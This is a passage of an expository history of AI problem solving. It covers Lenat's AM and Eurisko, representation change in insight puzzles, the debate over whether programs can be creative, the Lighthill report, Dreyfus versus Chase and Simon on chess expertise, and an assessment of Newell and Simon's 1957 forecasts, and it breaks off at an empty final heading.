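The Automated Mathematician (AM), a program from 1976, is a better test of the dispute than BACON. Douglas Lenat wrote AM as his doctoral project at Stanford. It started with some elementary ideas about sets and looked for interesting mathematics, without being given a theorem to prove or a table to summarise.

*The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1981) describes how AM worked. AM began with 115 concepts, such as sets, lists and union, and 243 heuristics. Each concept had about twenty slots for things like examples, generalisations and conjectures, most of them empty. AM kept an agenda of tasks, each of which was to fill a slot, along with the reasons for doing them, and worked on the task with the best reasons. Its heuristics could then fill the slot, define a new concept or add tasks to the agenda.

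In one chain of tasks, AM compared sets at random to find equal ones, but hardly any pairs were equal. This triggered a heuristic for creating less strict versions of equality. One version counted two lists as equal if they had the same length, which led to the concept of number.

Another heuristic was to look at the extreme cases of an operation. Once AM had multiplication and divisors, it used this heuristic to collect numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes. Those with exactly three, such as 4, 9 and 25, all turned out to be squares of primes. AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It could not prove either.

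AM also looked at the opposite extreme, numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. AM found a pattern in how these numbers factorise. Lenat had not known about these numbers, and later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them and found the same pattern in 1915.

The claim that programs only solve problems that people have already found is too strong, because nobody gave AM the problem of primes or of numbers with many divisors. AM also does not fit the 1957 definition of a problem very well. Each task was a small problem, but the run as a whole had no goal and no test that would end it. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a chapter of Lenat's own account, gives this as the reason the program was so hard to judge.

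According to the chapter, about 130 of AM's first 200 new concepts were acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen were significant. The rest were bad. One operation tested whether two things were equal and inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into a set. AM also often composed the operation of composition with itself, producing an operation that needed five others as inputs and had almost no use.

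Lenat tested whether AM's ratings of interest guided its search. When he gave every concept the same initial worth, AM's performance became noticeably worse but did not collapse. Removing just the concept of equality stopped it from discovering numbers. AM's discoveries therefore depended at least as much on what Lenat put in at the start as on its ratings. A person also had to finish the best results, because AM could not develop a good idea very far.

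### Why AM stalled

After the first 200 concepts, the quality fell sharply. Lenat gives these figures, using a slightly stricter count:

| Part of the run | Useful concepts | Poor concepts | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 125 | 75 | 62.5% |
| Next 300 | 29 | 271 | just under 10% |
| The later part again, with one new heuristic | 27 | 220 | 11% |

AM's heuristics came from set theory, but it was now working in number theory. It spent time on numbers that are both odd and even, which don't exist. It found that 3, 5 and 7 seem to be the only three consecutive primes that differ by two, but not the simple reason, which is that one of any three numbers spaced two apart is divisible by 3. Lenat added a heuristic that made AM favor conjectures linking a concept to the ideas used in defining it. Primes are defined through multiplication, so facts about primes and multiplication are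 more promising than facts about primes and addition. The heuristic removed about fifty poor concepts and two good ones. It would also have steered AM away from Goldbach's conjecture, which is about primes and addition.

Lenat concluded that AM needed to discover new heuristics as it entered new fields. Lenat and Brown recalled in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this had seemed straightforward, because heuristics could be one more subject for the program to explore. Lenat tried it in AM's successor, Eurisko, and found that discovering heuristics was much harder than inventing mathematics.

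The difficulty made him look again at why AM had worked. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language LISP and created new ones by altering the code. For example, it got from equality to number, one of the most important ideas in mathematics, by one small deletion. The LISP test for equal lists compares the first items, then applies itself to the rest of each list. Without the comparison of items, the test checks only that both lists run out at the same time, which means that they have the same length.

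This was partly due to the design of LISP. Lenat (1983) remarked that John McCarthy, who designed the language, had built ties to the foundations of mathematics into it. A small change to a LISP program that expresses one mathematical idea therefore has a fair chance of producing a program that expresses another. The same kind of change to a heuristic usually produced nonsense.

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared the published descriptions of AM with the details Lenat had given of the program, and found that some rules depended on phrases such as "structurally similar" that he had not explained. Much of the discovery might therefore have happened in code that readers could not assess. *Evaluating AM* partly supports their criticism, since it says that many heuristics were combined in large pieces of code rather than written as separate rules.

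It is hard to say how much of AM's success was due to LISP. Lenat estimated that a blind generator of definitions would face about 100^20, or 10^40, possibilities, almost none of them interesting, whereas nearly half of AM's proposals were worth something. But the heuristics worked by editing LISP, so that comparison reflects both the heuristics and the language. Separating their effects would have required a version of AM in a less suitable language. For Eurisko, Lenat designed a new language in which small changes to a heuristic would more often produce another usable one. The program could then search for heuristics, but much of its chance of finding good ones still depended on how a person had chosen to write them down.

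## Insight and changes of representation

Lenat's difficulty with Eurisko points to a general objection to the search account. A search explores a space that somebody has already described, but many creative solutions seem to come from describing the problem in a new way, after which little searching remains. If so, the search account explains only the easier part of solving these problems.

### The mutilated checkerboard

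The standard example is a puzzle that Psychology Today traces to the philosopher Max Black's 1946 book *Critical Thinking*. Somebody cuts two diagonally opposite corner squares off a checkerboard, leaving 62 squares. A domino covers two squares that share a side. Can 31 dominoes cover what is left?

Most people begin by laying dominoes. A state is then a board with some dominoes on it, an operator adds one more, and the goal is a fully covered board. Every attempt leaves at least two squares bare, but one failure doesn't prove that the next arrangement will fail. An uncut board can be covered in 12,988,816 ways, which gives some idea of how many arrangements they would have to rule out.

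The problem is easy to solve by counting colours. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so a domino always covers one black square and one white. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, so they cannot cover the board.

This argument replaces an enormous state space with a tiny one, in which a state is just the number of uncovered squares of each colour. The solver starts at (32, 30), and each domino reduces both numbers by one. After 30 dominoes the state is (2, 0), and no further domino will fit. The space is a line of 31 states that never reaches (0, 0). Because it does not record the squares' positions, it can prove only that a covering is impossible. A board with equal numbers of black and white squares may still be impossible to cover, for instance if a corner square has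 lost both its neighbours.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used the puzzle in *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999) to define a creative solution as one that involves concepts absent from both the statement of the problem and the general knowledge surrounding it. The definition applies to the solution, not to whoever found it. A checkerboard already has colours, but McCarthy counted them as a new element because people at first assume they are irrelevant. In 1964 he had offered the puzzle as a hard test for theorem-proving programs, because the obvious way of writing it in logic cannot express the colour argument.

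The puzzle led to an informal contest to find the least creative solution. Shmuel Winograd of IBM entered a proof that doesn't use the squares' colours. The top row of the cut board has seven squares. Dominoes lying within the row cover an even number of squares, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares there, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the third row, and so on. An odd number of dominoes therefore crosses each of the seven boundaries between rows, which makes the total number of vertical dominoes odd. The same reasoning from left to right gives an odd number of horizontal ones. The total number of dominoes must then be even, but covering the board takes 31.

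Winograd got the idea from a film about teaching mathematics by questions. In the film, a student began to count the dominoes leaving the top row, but the teacher interrupted and led him to the standard proof. Winograd wondered whether the student's own idea would have worked.

McCarthy eventually decided that this proof was creative too. The only proofs he excluded were those by computers, such as one by Mark Stickel's program. The program used 256 variables, one for each square and each of four directions, for whether a domino extends that way from the square. It searched for a consistent way to set them all and took 5.3 seconds on a 1990s personal computer to show that none exists.

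A person therefore has no hope of settling the question by trying coverings, but a machine can. Stickel's program settled it without anything resembling insight, which was hardly necessary on this board. The colour argument, however, works for every board with an even number of squares along each side, whereas the program has to be run again for each size.

### What selective search leaves out

In 1958, Newell and colleagues treated insight as search in a well-chosen order. Gestalt psychologists could reply that this leaves out restructuring, the change in how the solver sees the problem. The checkerboard problem supports them, because no order of placing dominoes can produce a covering, and the proof that no covering exists isn't an arrangement of dominoes.

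But the Gestalt psychologists never explained how a bad structure turns into a better one, and for that reason Ohlsson calls their theory as interesting as it was incomplete. They expected the final explanation to come from how the brain's cortex organises itself. Newell, Shaw and Simon could show every step of a search, but only after a person had chosen how to describe the problem.

### Amarel's redescriptions

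In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), the computer scientist Saul Amarel reformulated the missionaries and cannibals puzzle five times and examined how each change affected the search.

In his first formal version, every person has a name, and boarding, crossing and getting out are separate actions. Each of the six people may be on the left bank, on the right bank or in the boat, which holds at most two and may be at either bank. That makes 992 conceivable positions, including unsafe ones.

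Amarel then proved that the condition on safety in the boat is unnecessary, because nobody can be in danger there if nobody is in danger on either bank before and after the crossing. The solver can therefore treat a crossing as a single action and ignore what happens during it. With six people and a boat, each on one bank or the other, there are 2^7, or 128, positions.

It also makes no difference which missionary is which. Dropping the names leaves 32 three-item states. Most people now start from this description, which already incorporates two discoveries about the puzzle.

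His next reformulation treated the search as a proof that the goal can be reached. This made another regularity easier to use, though it did not itself make the search smaller. Reversing the order of the crossings in a solution and swapping the banks gives another solution. Each position therefore has a mirror image, in which the people and the boat have changed banks. After five crossings, the solver can reach the position with one missionary and one cannibal on the left and the boat on the right. Its mirror image has two missionaries, two cannibals and the boat on the left. One crossing connects the two positions, and the remaining five are the first five in reverse order. A solver who knows this has to search only five crossings deep, which gives 79 paths instead of 11,495.

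Amarel also plotted the positions on a grid, with the number of missionaries on the left bank along one axis and the number of cannibals there along the other. The safe points form a letter Z. On its top bar all the missionaries are on the left bank, on its bottom bar none are, and on its diagonal there are as many missionaries as cannibals on the left bank. A solution runs along the top bar, jumps to the diagonal, then jumps to the bottom bar and runs along it to the end. The sixth crossing, where people often get stuck, brings back one missionary and one cannibal because that keeps the position on the diagonal. Amarel found that people solved the puzzle much more easily when he presented it as a path across this grid.

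The grid also applies to larger groups. With *N* missionaries and *N* cannibals, both jumps are possible only if the boat holds at least (*N* + 1)/2 people. So five of each can't cross in a boat for two, and the grid shows why without any search. A boat for four can take any number across by carrying two of each over and bringing one of each back until everyone has crossed.

In the last version, a move is a whole stretch of the route, such as "go along the top bar and jump to the diagonal". The solver needs to consider only the points where stretches join. If the boat holds *k* people, there are at most 5 + *k* of these points, compared with 2(*N* + 1)² positions in the version that counts people. For nine missionaries, nine cannibals and a boat for four, that is at most 9 instead of 200. In Amarel's example, nine missionaries and one cannibal start on the left and eight cannibals start on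 the right, and the two groups must change sides. Three large moves solve the problem, and they expand into 15 crossings.

These figures are a serious difficulty for any theory that begins with a given state space. Most of the reduction came from changing the description, and very little from choosing better moves within one. Amarel found the regularities himself. He thought programs of the time could prove the mirror-image rule once somebody had proposed it, and could make some of the simpler reformulations. Looking for a useful regularity was harder, and he called this theorem finding, as opposed to theorem proving. He left open whether the grid would help a machine, or helps people only because they are good at seeing shapes.

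### Kaplan and Simon's four boards

Simon returned to the question two decades later with Craig Kaplan, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon. Their paper *In Search of Insight* (1990) used the mutilated checkerboard problem because people find it so hard. One graduate student in chemical engineering worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

They suspected that people fail because they don't notice that the two kinds of square matter, so they made four versions of the board. One had blank squares, one had the usual two colours, one had the words "black" and "pink" written on its squares, and one had the words "bread" and "butter". All four have the same state space, so a program that laid dominoes would treat them alike.

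People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as those with the blank one. The experimenter gave hints to people who seemed stuck. The bread-and-butter group needed one hint on average, and the blank group needed just over three. Results for the other two boards fell in between. Solvers can easily ignore colours because checkerboards normally have them, but the words "bread" and "butter" seem to be there for a reason.

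Kaplan and Simon explained insight as a search on two levels. At the lower level, a person searches within one problem space by laying dominoes. At the upper level, the person searches among problem spaces for a better one. People can't generate every possible problem space, so they need heuristics at this level too. The most important was to notice what stays constant. Whenever somebody places 30 dominoes, the two squares left over have the same colour. A solver who notices this after several failures has a reason to think about colour. Kaplan and Simon found that fast solvers noticed more of these constants than slow solvers did, and noticed them sooner.

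This is an ingenious defense of the theory, because it accepts that people change their description of a problem and treats that change as a kind of search. It also gives failed attempts a use, since they supply observations that may lead to a better description.

Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich (1995), in *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?*, argued that no result could count against a two-level search. If people behave in a surprising way, a researcher can always add another description or heuristic to the upper level. Even a theory in which people never change their description counts as a two-level search, with just one point in the upper level. Wolf and colleagues thought the finding about constants was important, but they also thought psychologists could have reached it without mentioning search. They suggested a different test. If noticing the pairing of colours is what matters, people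 who have not noticed it should struggle even when told which description to use.

The two-level scheme predicts nothing by itself. Once Kaplan and Simon had specified their heuristics, though, they could predict that labels drawing attention to the pairs would help people solve the problem faster, and the experiment could have contradicted this prediction. But the experiment tested only the part of their account about noticing. To show that people search among descriptions, an experiment would also have to show them generating several descriptions, comparing them and rejecting some. Kaplan and Simon admitted that they still had to find out what makes a person stop searching for a solution and start looking for a better problem space.

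### Ohlsson's theory of representational change

Ohlsson had been developing a different explanation since the 1980s. According to *Intuition and Insight*, his theory of representational change combines the Gestalt idea of restructuring with the search account. In this theory, people describe a new problem in terms of what they already know, which can add restrictions that the problem doesn't contain. The solver then searches a space that contains no solution and reaches an impasse, in which every idea fails or no more ideas come. The impasse is a precondition for insight. It allows the description to change, and the solver may suddenly see a way to the goal.

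Ohlsson proposed that the description could change when a solver drops an unnecessary restriction, breaks a familiar pattern into its parts, or adds missing information, such as the colours of the checkerboard. He thought these changes happen largely in memory and outside conscious control. A failed attempt weakens the ideas behind it, so others can become active.

Ohlsson and several colleagues tested the theory with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver has to make each equation true by moving one stick:

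| False equation | Solution | What the solver has to give up |
|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | the idea that the numbers are fixed |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | the idea that the plus sign is fixed |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | the idea that an equation has one equals sign and an operation |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | the habit of seeing X as a single shape |

The theory predicts that people will find it harder to give up a general assumption about equations than one about a particular number. It also predicts that they will have trouble taking apart the numeral X, because its two crossed sticks have no meaning of their own, whereas the sticks in III each stand for 1. The experiments confirmed this. Nearly everyone solved equations like the first quickly, but far fewer solved those like the third.

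These results are compatible with a search theory, because a solver who tries changing the numbers first, then the signs, and only then the form of the equation will also find the third puzzle hardest. The two theories differ over what happens when the solver gets stuck. Kaplan and Simon hold that the solver uses heuristics to search for a new description, while Ohlsson holds that the new description arises without a search, after activity in memory has shifted.

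Recent research hasn't settled on one of these. *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra* allows that restructuring may come from either deliberate analysis or unconscious processes. *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?* instead distinguishes ordinary problems from insight problems. It compares an ordinary problem to a labyrinth, much as Newell, Shaw and Simon had compared a problem to a maze. In an ordinary problem, the solver explores and backs out of dead ends, whereas an insight problem has critical points at which the solver has misunderstood something.

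Katona's five-square problem suggests that search and changes of representation aren't so separate. The five squares are made of 16 matchsticks, some shared by two squares, and the solver has to move three sticks to leave four squares. Four squares with no shared sides need exactly 16 sticks, so the solver has to stop thinking of squares that touch along a side, but must still work out which three sticks to move. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports an experiment with 168 people and explains their behaviour with a model that combines search and changes of description. Separate hints had little effect, which would make sense if people need both, because a better description is of little use to a solver who still can't find the moves.

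*Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reports that chess players solved the mutilated checkerboard faster than other people, which counts against the idea that knowledge gets in the way. They were probably not just better at puzzles, because they had no advantage on an eight-coin puzzle in which chess knowledge is useless. Chess players think about the colour of squares all the time, since a bishop never leaves its own colour. Prior knowledge evidently helps or hinders depending on what it makes a person notice, which agrees well with Kaplan and Simon. Ohlsson's theory can also allow for the result, since people who already have the useful description don't need to change theirs.

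The chess players were more certain of their solution but reported less pleasure and surprise, and said the answer came less suddenly. A sudden "Aha!" therefore seems to depend on how unexpected the solution is. Still, *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* found that people who had this feeling were more likely to be right, though the link was weaker for matchstick puzzles than for some other spatial puzzles.

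However, a special feeling is poor evidence for a special process. Ormerod and Ross, who review the rival accounts, call conflating the two a "phenomenological fallacy" and want psychologists to study the feeling and the process of discovery separately. Some puzzles also produce one without the other. In a classification that appears in *What makes an insight problem?*, anagrams involve a sudden break in the solver's thinking but don't count as insight problems.

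### Exploring a space and transforming it

Insight puzzles have an answer that the experimenter knows. Margaret Boden, who distinguished ideas new to a person from ideas new to history, wanted to describe larger changes in art and science. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she called an established way of thinking a conceptual space. The rules of chess, the conventions of tonal music and the principles of a branch of chemistry each define one.

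A person can be creative by combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, or by exploring a conceptual space and finding possibilities that nobody had noticed in it. Boden considers the deepest cases to be those in which somebody transforms the space by dropping or changing one of its rules. Her best-known example is August Kekulé's account of benzene in the 1860s. Chemists described carbon compounds as open chains of atoms, but no open chain explained how benzene behaves. Kekulé closed the chain into a ring. The rules for chains excluded rings, so even a more thorough chemist could not have found this structure by searching among the chains.

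Whether Kekulé explored a space or transformed it depends on how somebody states the rules that define the space. A ring is outside the space of all chains of carbon atoms, but inside the space of all arrangements in which each carbon atom has four bonds. Boden's distinction therefore applies to the rules that a thinker actually used, which historians can only infer.

Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist, turned the idea into a formal framework in *A Preliminary Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems* (2006). He began with a universe of all possible concepts and three sets of rules, called R, T and E. R determines which concepts belong to the conceptual space, T determines how the thinker moves from one concept to another, and E determines how valuable a concept is. Exploring means using T to look for concepts that score highly under E, while transforming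 means changing R or T.

Wiggins noticed that the rules can themselves be written in some language. All the sets of rules in that language form another universe, which a thinker can explore with a further R, T and E. On this view, transformation is exploration of that universe of rule sets.

The river puzzle with five missionaries, five cannibals and a boat for two shows how this works:

| | Lower level | Upper level |
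|---|---|---|
| What the solver searches | positions of the people and the boat | sets of rules for the crossing |
| R, what is allowed | safe positions, two people in the boat | changes that the solver is prepared to consider |
| T, how the solver proceeds | one crossing at a time | one change of rule at a time |
| E, what counts as good | everybody is across | the lower search now succeeds |

The lower-level search fails because a boat for two is too small. At the upper level, the solver might try a boat for three, which allows a solution in eleven crossings. Wiggins named several kinds of failure that could lead to such a change. The conceptual space may contain nothing of value, or it may contain something valuable that T can't reach. T may also produce an idea that R excludes. If the idea scores highly under E, the thinker has a reason to change R to include it.

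Wiggins's framework shows that a search program can, in principle, change its own space if it stores its rules in a form it can edit. Eurisko did this for heuristics, which belong to T in Wiggins's terms, but its history shows a large gap between what is possible in principle and a working method. The upper search also takes a lot of computation, because judging a single rule change may require a complete search at the lower level.

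Somebody still has to supply the rules at the upper level. In the example, a solver who considers only bigger boats will never think of a bridge. A third level could change that restriction, but it would need rules too. Since any change of rules counts as a move at the upper level, Wolf and colleagues' complaint about Kaplan and Simon also applies here. Wiggins intended a framework for comparing creative systems, and this generality is useful for that purpose, though it would be a fault in a psychological theory.

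Gizzi and colleagues describe a robot that had to discover that it could push a box onto a light switch. They write such a change of representation as C′ = f(C), where C is the robot's original space of states and actions, and f is any function that turns it into a space C′ with the missing concepts. The program therefore computes the new space from what it already has. The researchers mention undirected exploration as one way to find such concepts, but warn that it may take too much computation when the space is large.

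### The state space paradox

For some critics, this last point shows that the whole project is impossible. Akın and Wu (2024), in *State Space Paradox of Computational Research in Creativity*, came to that conclusion at Carnegie Mellon, the university where Simon had taught. Their argument has six steps:

1. A creative solution requires a new problem space, or a change to the one given at the start.
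2. A problem space consists of an initial state I, conditions C on the permitted steps, and the characteristics T of a final state.
3. A creative program would therefore have to generate a new I, C and T.
4. It can do this only by applying the C it already has to its own I, or to states it has derived from I.
5. Whatever it generates in this way belongs to its original state space.
6. A program therefore can't leave its state space, and can't be creative as an open system can.

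Akın and Wu argue that the obvious solution, letting a program alter its own rules, only puts one closed system inside another. A genetic algorithm, for example, represents designs as strings of symbols, varies the strings at random and keeps the better ones. A more elaborate version also alters the form of the strings.

The first step is open to doubt, because a new proof or a surprising chess move can be creative without changing any rules. Boden's category of exploration includes such cases. But the main weakness is that "state space" means two different things in the fourth and fifth steps.

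In the earlier example, a program starts from the number 2 and may double a number or add 3. It can never reach 1, because both steps make the number larger. Suppose that the program keeps its steps in a list and, when it is stuck, may add the reverse of any step already there. It adds halving and reaches 1 immediately. The number 1 was outside the original space of reachable numbers, so the program has left that space. But both lists of steps were among the things the program could write in its memory, so it is still inside the much larger space of everything it could ever do.

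Akın and Wu's conclusion is true of the larger space, but only because that space contains whatever the program does. Their first step was about the space of the problem. To get from that step to their conclusion, they would have to show that a program can't change a problem's space while staying inside the space of its own possible behaviour, but the number program does both. Their formula obscures this difficulty by making the new I, C and T a subset of the old space, which treats the description of a new space as the same kind of thing as the states inside it.

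Confinement to the larger space need not be much of a limit, either. A program that prints every possible string of letters is closed in Akın and Wu's sense, but like the monkeys that gave the British Museum algorithm its name, it would eventually produce every novel that could be written in those letters. It is useless only because it has no way to distinguish good novels from nonsense.

The shorter proof of theorem 2.85 showed that rules can imply a result that nobody had foreseen. Akın and Wu describe how the artist Harold Cohen gave his painting program AARON some rules about colour, then found himself asking "How did it come up with that?" They accept that a program can cause a sudden insight in somebody who watches it, but credit the creativity to the person.

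They also argue that people prize creative work partly because it is rare, so if machines produced a lot of it, people would value it less and change what they meant by "creative". That may well happen, but it would be a fact about what people value, and it would apply equally if a million more people took up painting.

The same six steps can be applied to a person. Suppose an architect abandons the client's brief and proposes a different one. The brain processes that produced the new brief were available beforehand, and they worked on what the architect already knew and what came in through the senses. Every thought the architect later has belongs to the space of thoughts that this brain could reach. If the fourth and fifth steps rule out creativity in a program, they also rule it out in the architect.

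Akın and Wu avoid this result by calling the human being an open system that changes the starting point, the methods and the range of acceptable solutions "at will". They may mean that people constantly take in new information, but a program with a camera or an internet connection does too. Its designer fixes the format of the input, but nobody fixes what the camera will see. For their claim about people, Akın and Wu cite *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, in which Simon argued that a system with a large enough memory could revise a problem in the same way.

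They could also mean that human thought doesn't follow rules that a machine could carry out. They come close to saying this when they write that people have concepts that no words or symbols can express. If that is true, and if creative work depends on such concepts, then programs have a real limit that people do not. But this is a claim about the human mind, so it needs evidence from the study of minds, which an argument about state spaces doesn't provide.

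## Limits of scale and knowledge

Most programs of the 1950s and 1960s failed on large problems because they ran out of time before reaching a solution, even if they could have found one in principle.

A rule of thumb that removes a fixed share of the choices only slows the growth in the number of paths. In the earlier example of ten choices at each step, a weak rule discards half of them and keeps the right one nine times in ten. An expert's rule might keep only two choices and include the right one 99 times in 100.

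| | Paths over 6 steps | Paths over 20 steps | Chance of keeping the right path over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000,000 | 10^20 | 100% |
| Weak rule | 15,625 | about 95 trillion | 12% |
| Expert's rule | 64 | 1,048,576 | 82% |

A computer that examines a million paths a second needs about three years to search all the twenty-step paths that the weak rule leaves, and it will probably find nothing. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can search paths only about four steps longer.

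General heuristics tend to be weak. The General Problem Solver could use means-ends analysis on eleven kinds of task because the method assumed so little about any of them, and for the same reason it gave little help with a hard problem. Simon recalled that after the first programs, Newell worked increasingly on their limitations and inflexibility. Simon's former student Edward Feigenbaum took a different approach with DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of a molecule from measurements of its fragments. DENDRAL also generated and tested candidates, but it used chemists' detailed knowledge to rule out most structures before generating them.

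### Lighthill's report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill to assess AI. Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge from outside the field, spent two months reading about it. The council published his survey with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill thought that AI had disappointed nearly everyone, and he singled out one general cause, a failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that it soon cancels out any gain from a faster machine. He thought this had defeated theorem provers in the tradition of Hao Wang's fast prover, which used the systematic procedures of logic. It also confined speech recognition to tiny vocabularies, such as the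 ten digits. Terry Winograd's much-admired program could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on a table, but Lighthill expected the explosion to stop anyone from extending it to a much wider subject.

Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he defined them as stored human experience of a type of problem. The best chess programs played about as well as an experienced amateur in an English county club, and people had written all the programs' chess knowledge into the formula for evaluating positions. He wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human" and that the computer supplied speed and reliability.

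The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied to Lighthill in the same volume that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that their field would be "a dull subject indeed" if huge random searches were enough. He didn't think it mattered who supplied the heuristics, because one of the field's aims was to learn how to express knowledge in a form that guides a search. He called Lighthill's doubt about very large stores of knowledge almost an act of faith. But he admitted that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics, a problem Lenat later failed to solve with Eurisko.

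Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly sided with Lighthill but pointed to one general result about heuristics, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael. It applies to a best-first search that adds the length of the path so far to an estimate of the length remaining, and always extends the path with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path the search selects is as short as any other. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is an estimate of this kind. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a good estimate. An estimate of zero everywhere also meets its condition but gives the search no guidance.

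Donald Michie, who founded the AI group at Edinburgh, listed other general methods, including alpha-beta pruning for games, which lets a program skip the remaining replies to a move once it has found one that refutes it. With 35 legal moves in every position, looking six moves ahead produces about 1.84 billion lines of play. In the best case, a program using alpha-beta pruning examines 85,749 of them and chooses the same move as a full search. This roughly doubles the depth it can reach in a given time, but the number of lines still grows exponentially with depth.

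McCarthy gave the American view in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, writing that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics. The General Problem Solver, he said, was among the schemes whose inventors had expected them to handle any problem once somebody added the specific knowledge, and these hopes had led to mistaken published predictions. McCarthy was an optimist himself. He had bet £250 that chess programs would get much better by 1978, and lost when the Scottish master David Levy beat the strongest program that year.

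Newell, Shaw and Simon already knew about the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill criticized, since they had worked out in 1957 how long the British Museum algorithm would take. His criticism was still fair, because knowing about the explosion had not given researchers a remedy that worked outside small problems, and the remedies of 1973 depended on people writing in the knowledge by hand. He also thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, and he was right. His report caused funders to lose confidence in British AI for almost a decade.

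### Dreyfus and what experts notice

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, thought that faster or better-guided search would never be enough. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which he wrote for RAND, he discussed a chess player's protocol from Newell and Simon's own research. The player remarks that an opposing rook is undefended, then works through ways to take advantage of it. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out" and agreed that a program could do it. He called the first step, noticing the rook, "zeroing in". The player had not reported checking the pieces one by one before the rook caught his attention.

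If a programmer added a rule to look for undefended pieces, the program would need another rule for deciding when they matter, because every position has countless features and most are irrelevant at that moment. It would then need a rule for applying that second rule. Dreyfus concluded that skilled people see what is relevant in the situation as a whole, without following rules or searching. A chess program written at MIT beat him in 1967, but the loss doesn't affect his argument, which was about how people play.

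Simon's answer was that experts recognise patterns they have stored. The main evidence comes from an experiment in *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), which built on work by de Groot. A master, a strong club player and a beginner each looked at a chess position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

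The master therefore didn't have an exceptional memory in general. The timing suggested how he remembered the pieces. Players put pieces down in bursts, and pieces within a burst tended to belong together, for instance because one defended another. Chase and Simon treated any pause longer than two seconds as the boundary between two "chunks". A chunk is a familiar group that takes up only one place in short-term memory. The master's chunks were larger. He also remembered rather more of them, which a fixed limit on short-term memory does not explain.

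Three players is a very small sample, but the main result has held up. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. *Expert Chess Memory*, which repeated the study with different apparatus, confirmed the two-second boundary and found that masters used substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

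Simon usually estimated that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Each could work like the condition of a production rule, so that seeing a familiar pattern brings a plausible move to mind, much as seeing a word brings its meaning to mind. On this account, the player noticed the rook because he had seen hundreds like it, and he needed no chain of rules to work out that it mattered. Chase and Simon still thought that a master searches ahead, with recognition supplying the few moves worth considering. This is the difference between the last two rows of the table above.

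In the 1980s Dreyfus and his brother Stuart asked an international master to play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. The master more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The brothers took this as evidence that experts don't need analysis, but the result fits Simon's theory equally well, since recognition is fast and leaves the mind free for arithmetic.

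Another of Dreyfus's objections is harder to answer. A chunk is a particular arrangement of pieces, but a good player can see that two quite different arrangements play the same role. A list of 50,000 patterns doesn't explain this without an account of what makes two positions alike. Simon had shown that noticing could have a mechanism, which Dreyfus had doubted. But Simon's explanation accepted much of Dreyfus's description, because finding what is relevant was no longer a search. It also required a store of knowledge far larger than anyone was likely to write by hand.

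### Four forecasts for 1967

In their 1957 banquet speech, Simon and Newell made four forecasts about what computers would do within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them.

| Within ten years | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | May 1997, thirty years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | May 2026, with a weaker claimant in October 1996 |
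| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | the 1990s at the earliest, with no agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | not fulfilled |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula people had tuned. It therefore won more by the speed Lighthill had described than by the selective search Newell and Simon had in mind.

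It is hardest to say when the music forecast was fulfilled. Simon and Newell already knew of a computer at the University of Illinois that composed by generate-and-test, choosing notes at random and rejecting those that broke the rules of counterpoint. A competent judge had told Simon that the result was interesting. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, for genuine Bach. However, a concert audience is not a group of critics, and the program recombined material from Bach's own scores.

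Programs became important in the study of memory, language and problem solving, but most theories of personality or social behaviour were never written as programs.

When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where the chess forecast had been published, Simon sent him the reference and called all four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons, adding, "Some people never seem to learn" (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). At the time, only the chess forecast had clearly come true. Simon may have been judging the forecasts' direction and not their dates, but the speech gave each one ten years.

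### The theorem forecast in 2026

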